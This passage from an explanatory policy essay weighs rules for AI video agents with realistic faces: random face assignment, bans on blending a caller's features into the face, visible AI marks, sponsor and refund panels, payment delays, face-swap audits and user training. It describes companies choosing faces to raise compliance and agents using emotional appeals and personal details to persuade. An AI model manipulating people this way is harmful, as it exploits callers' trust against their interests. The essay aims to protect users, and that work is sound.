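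Other rules would let companies use realistic faces but limit their control over which face a caller sees. If software picked the face at random, the company would lose the benefit of choosing. The drawback is small, mostly a less consistent brand. Someone else would have to supply the pool of faces, because the company could otherwise fill it with faces that had all done well in tests.

Letting users choose the agent's face seems fairer and makes it clear that the face is only a chosen appearance. But it could backfire, because a caller who picks a favourite from a menu reveals which faces they trust, something the company would normally need many of that caller's ratings to learn. It is not known whether choosing a face makes people more sceptical of it or more attached to it, so a random face seems the safer default for a sales agent. The argument for choice is stronger for a tutor or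 a companion, which people may have to look at for months.

Another rule would forbid companies to select faces by sales or by compliance, meaning how often people do what the agent asks. It targets the forty-face procedure but leaves a clinic free to pick a kind-looking nurse. In a chained system, an engineer could easily follow the rule by keeping the identity of the face out of the data that the sales software learns from. Companies could get around it by selecting faces by something that correlates with sales, such as call length or customer satisfaction, so the rule would have to cover any measure of how callers respond.

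If the company keeps no record of which face each caller saw, nobody can find out later whether one face sold far more pills than the others. An outside auditor could keep that record instead.

A ban on blending the user's features into the agent's face is the easiest of these rules to defend. In experiments by Bailenson and colleagues, voters felt more favorable toward unfamiliar candidates whose faces had been blended with their own, and did not notice the blending. The ban would hardly restrict honest companies. Because a company could still pick a ready-made face that matches the user's apparent age and ethnic group, the ban should also cover such matching unless the user asks for it, since some patients may well want an AI nurse who looks like people from their own community.

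### What appears next to the face

A permanently visible mark would keep reminding callers that they are talking to an AI. It addresses the fourth step of the argument, which requires that the face still influence people who know this. Labels seem to correct people's beliefs about an agent more than they change their behavior, so there is little reason to expect a large effect on sales.

People may also stop noticing a permanent mark. Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* compares AI notices with web banners, which people have learned to ignore, and favours giving people information when they need to act on it. For the supplement company, that moment is just before payment. A small permanent mark combined with a spoken reminder at the checkout would probably work better than either alone, although no experiment has compared them.

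Companies have a reason to dislike the mark, which is meant to remind people that they are talking to a machine. Tavus' chief executive, Hassaan Raza, wants computing to become "invisible", so that people on a call think about the conversation and forget the machine. A company that had to show the mark could make it tiny or pale, so the rule would need to set a minimum size and contrast.

Hidden marks in a video file can't replace visible ones. Microsoft can attach a record of origin to its avatars' videos, but only to finished files made in batches, according to its *Content credentials*. This excludes live calls. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that even when a file has been marked, a check may find nothing because someone has removed the record or degraded the watermark.

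Of the rules here, showing the agent's record, sponsor and incentives has the best evidence behind it. It acts on the second step by giving callers something more useful than a face to base a decision on. In Rezlescu and colleagues' trust game, the advantage of a trustworthy face fell from 42% to less than 7% once players could see a partner's record. The panel beside the supplement agent might read: "Sold by Acme Health, which keeps €25 of the €40 price. 310 of the last 1,000 buyers asked for a refund."

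Those figures are invented, and real ones would be harder to get than a trust-game score. Players in the trust game saw an accurate record of the behaviour that mattered to them, whereas a refund rate is weak evidence of whether pills relieve pain. New companies have no record, and dishonest ones can publish a false one. The record should belong to the company rather than the agent, or a company with a bad reputation could start again by giving its agent a new face and name. A payment provider already knows how many buyers dispute a charge, so it might be a more reliable source than the seller.

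### A pause before paying

The last rule would require a delay or a second channel before a high-stakes action. It would not change people's first impression, but it would give them time away from the face before they commit. Neely (2026), in *Tavus and face-to-face AI*, recommends calling back on a known number and confirming any change of payment through a channel the caller did not supply.

This is good advice against impostors. Someone who gets a video call from a "grandson" in trouble can hang up and call the real one. It helps less against the supplement company, which is who it says it is. A delay would be more useful there. The company could send a plain text message the next day and take payment only if the customer replied.

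There is no direct evidence that a day's delay weakens the effect of a trustworthy face, but it gives the customer time to look up the pills or ask a pharmacist, and such outside information seems to reduce reliance on faces. The delay is inconvenient, which could be serious if a patient agreed to a blood test but never confirmed it. Limiting the rule to payments above a certain sum would avoid most of this inconvenience, though companies might then split a large order into small ones. The customer must also confirm without the avatar present, because otherwise the agent could ring back and repeat the sales pitch.

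### People who benefit from a face

Some people may be better off with a face, and a strict rule would take it from them. *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly* (McDowell, 2026) makes this case for Runway, which sells characters generated from a single image. A student can practise a conversation a hundred times without being judged, and a customer can get help in any language at any hour. *AI human avatars* (Pavis and Lees, 2025) also lists accessibility among the reasons British businesses adopt avatars. Someone who reads poorly can follow a spoken explanation, and someone who is hard of hearing may find it easier to follow if they can watch the lips and the software draws them accurately. In a study by Javor and colleagues, patients with Parkinson's disease trusted avatars more than photographs of people, so a face might help some patients accept good advice.

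Much of this benefit is hoped for and has not been measured. A voice without a face already offers endless patience and many languages, and helps people who can't read well. The argument is good enough to rule out a complete ban on faces in health care, but designers could address it by making the face optional and having voice and text work equally well.

A dull or ugly default face would cause its own problems. If regulators required agents to look less trustworthy than average, they would be using the features of real people as a warning sign. The same bland face could also put off one group of callers more than another. *Implicit bias and experience influence overall but not relative trustworthiness judgment* found that viewers' bias and experience affect how much they trust faces of another race in general, but not which of those faces they trust most.

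A standard of blandness would also be hard to set fairly. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* describes work by Gosetti and colleagues, who showed white Western participants 1,200 faces from each of three groups: Black African, East Asian and white European. The faces varied in the same ways in each group. Well-known models of what makes a face look trustworthy worked for the white faces but failed for the others. A regulator who used such a model to set a limit could ban harmless faces in one group and miss persuasive ones in another. Choosing agents' faces at random from a varied pool doesn't remove people's biases, but it avoids showing everyone the same face.

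### A face-swap audit

An audit could show whether any of these rules are worth applying to a particular agent. The auditor changes only the face and keeps the agent, script, voice and response time the same. The auditor randomly assigns each caller to a face that people rate high in trustworthiness or one they rate low, and compares how many callers in each group do what the agent asks.

This is a smaller job than the experiment needed to find out how faces and arguments interact, because it asks only whether the face changes compliance with one agent. Suppose the supplement agent offers a free sample in return for an address, and 50% of callers accept when the face looks untrustworthy. The auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of callers needed in each group is

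*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm if the face makes no difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. The whole audit takes about 3,120 callers. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 380 callers per group, and a two-point difference about 9,800 per group.

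If 780 of the 1,560 callers shown an untrustworthy face accept, and 858 of the 1,560 shown a trustworthy one do, the difference is five percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 8.5. If the two groups accept equally often, the range is about −3.5 to +3.5 points, which would not prove that the face has no effect. A deployer shouldn't pass an audit just because it tested too few callers to detect an effect. The regulator should decide beforehand how large an effect is acceptable and require the whole range to fall below it.

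Like the larger experiment, the audit needs many pairs of faces. With 20 pairs, about 78 callers would see each version of each face. If the effect varies a lot across pairs, the auditor needs more pairs, and adding callers for the same 20 won't solve this. The people who rate the faces should resemble the agent's customers and should rate each ethnic group's faces separately, given what Gosetti and colleagues found.

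Comparing callers who see high-rated faces with callers who see low-rated ones measures how much faces can matter. That difference overstates the company's gain if it would otherwise have used an ordinary face. A third group of callers could see the face the company actually uses, and a fourth could see faces drawn at random from a catalogue. The difference between those two groups' results measures how much the company gains by choosing its face.

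The audit raises an ethical problem because it may lead some people to buy things they don't need. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on how an AI assistant's warmth and personalisation affect trust, faced a similar problem. The researchers told the assistant to argue that experts had exaggerated a risk, and never told participants about this instruction, even afterwards. They judged the danger to be low because the city, its flood barrier and the budget were fictional. An auditor who studies real customers can't make that argument, so the script should be true, and the auditor should tell the callers about the test afterwards and offer them their money back.

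### What the makers promise

Pavis and Lees report that organisations lack guidance on buying and managing avatars, so many of them will probably accept the vendor's defaults. The vendors' policies cover consent, disclosure and banned subjects, but barely address the choice of face.

Tavus is withholding its most convincing model, Griffin, from public release for now. Lyon quotes the company as saying that Griffin needs "safety considerations before it can be released publicly". In October 2026 the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that Tavus was developing a compulsory disclosure feature and working with AI safety organisations, and that it would not release the full version until it had settled questions of legal compliance.

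Tavus' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) requires customers on the company's existing platform to tell users "clearly and prominently" that they are dealing with an AI. Customers also need prior approval for political advertising and may not offer personalised medical, legal or financial advice without a qualified professional. But according to Tavus' *EU AI Act Compliance*, the agent by default announces itself as an AI only on calls with the setting "eu". On those calls, it speaks one sentence before the greeting while a banner stays on the screen. Customers can turn this announcement off.

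An American company that keeps the default settings could therefore break its contract with Tavus without realising it. Outside Europe, those settings also let the agent read emotions from the caller's face and voice. Tavus describes itself on its website as built on "full disclosure". It could bring the product closer to that description just by making the announcement the default everywhere.

Since August 2026, Anam, another avatar company, has included an AI disclosure notice in the services it controls, but customers who build their own interface must add one themselves. Anam's *AI avatar disclosure* (2026) says that EU rules don't require a visual notice to stay on screen throughout a call, so a permanent mark would go beyond what Anam thinks the law requires.

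Runway comes closest to following the rule against faces in sensitive areas. McDowell says the company restricts characters from giving medical, legal or financial advice and from imitating therapy. Runway encourages disclosure and requires it in some contexts. McDowell also asks whether people's instinctive trust in faces creates ethical obligations when avatars are used for persuasion or sales, but leaves the question open. In March 2026 McDowell thought few people would mistake a character for a real person but expected this to change very quickly, and Tavus announced Griffin less than seven months later.

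### Training the people who meet the agent

Users might also learn to resist manipulation. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy model answers, and pick the reply that would earn the higher reward. They also see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

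The 274 participants then chatted with an AI agent by text. It asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. Those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of complying with the agent. In the comparison group, 32.4% gave money to the agent that named no cause, and the same cut in odds would lower that to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1% to 66% lower odds, and participants knew they would not really pay.

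The game also made people less likely to donate to the charity or choose the featured hotel, so it seems to have built general resistance. But players may also have become more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, players pledged more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). Participants' ratings of their own AI literacy did not explain the effect, and Fan and colleagues don't yet know how long it lasts.

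None of the agents had a face, and training people to distrust their first impressions may be harder. *Learning to Unveil* tried to teach medical students not to let a patient's race or apparent trustworthiness affect their judgement of pain. Students who did not get the training also changed, perhaps because a test of their own biases had made them more aware. *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* notes that few studies of bias education have measured behaviour, and those that have rarely find an improvement.

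Even an effective course would reach only the people who took it, and the older women who bought cooking oil from Xiaohai are unlikely to sign up. Companies could also adapt. If the supplement company kept testing faces on callers who had taken the course, it would gradually find faces that still worked on them.
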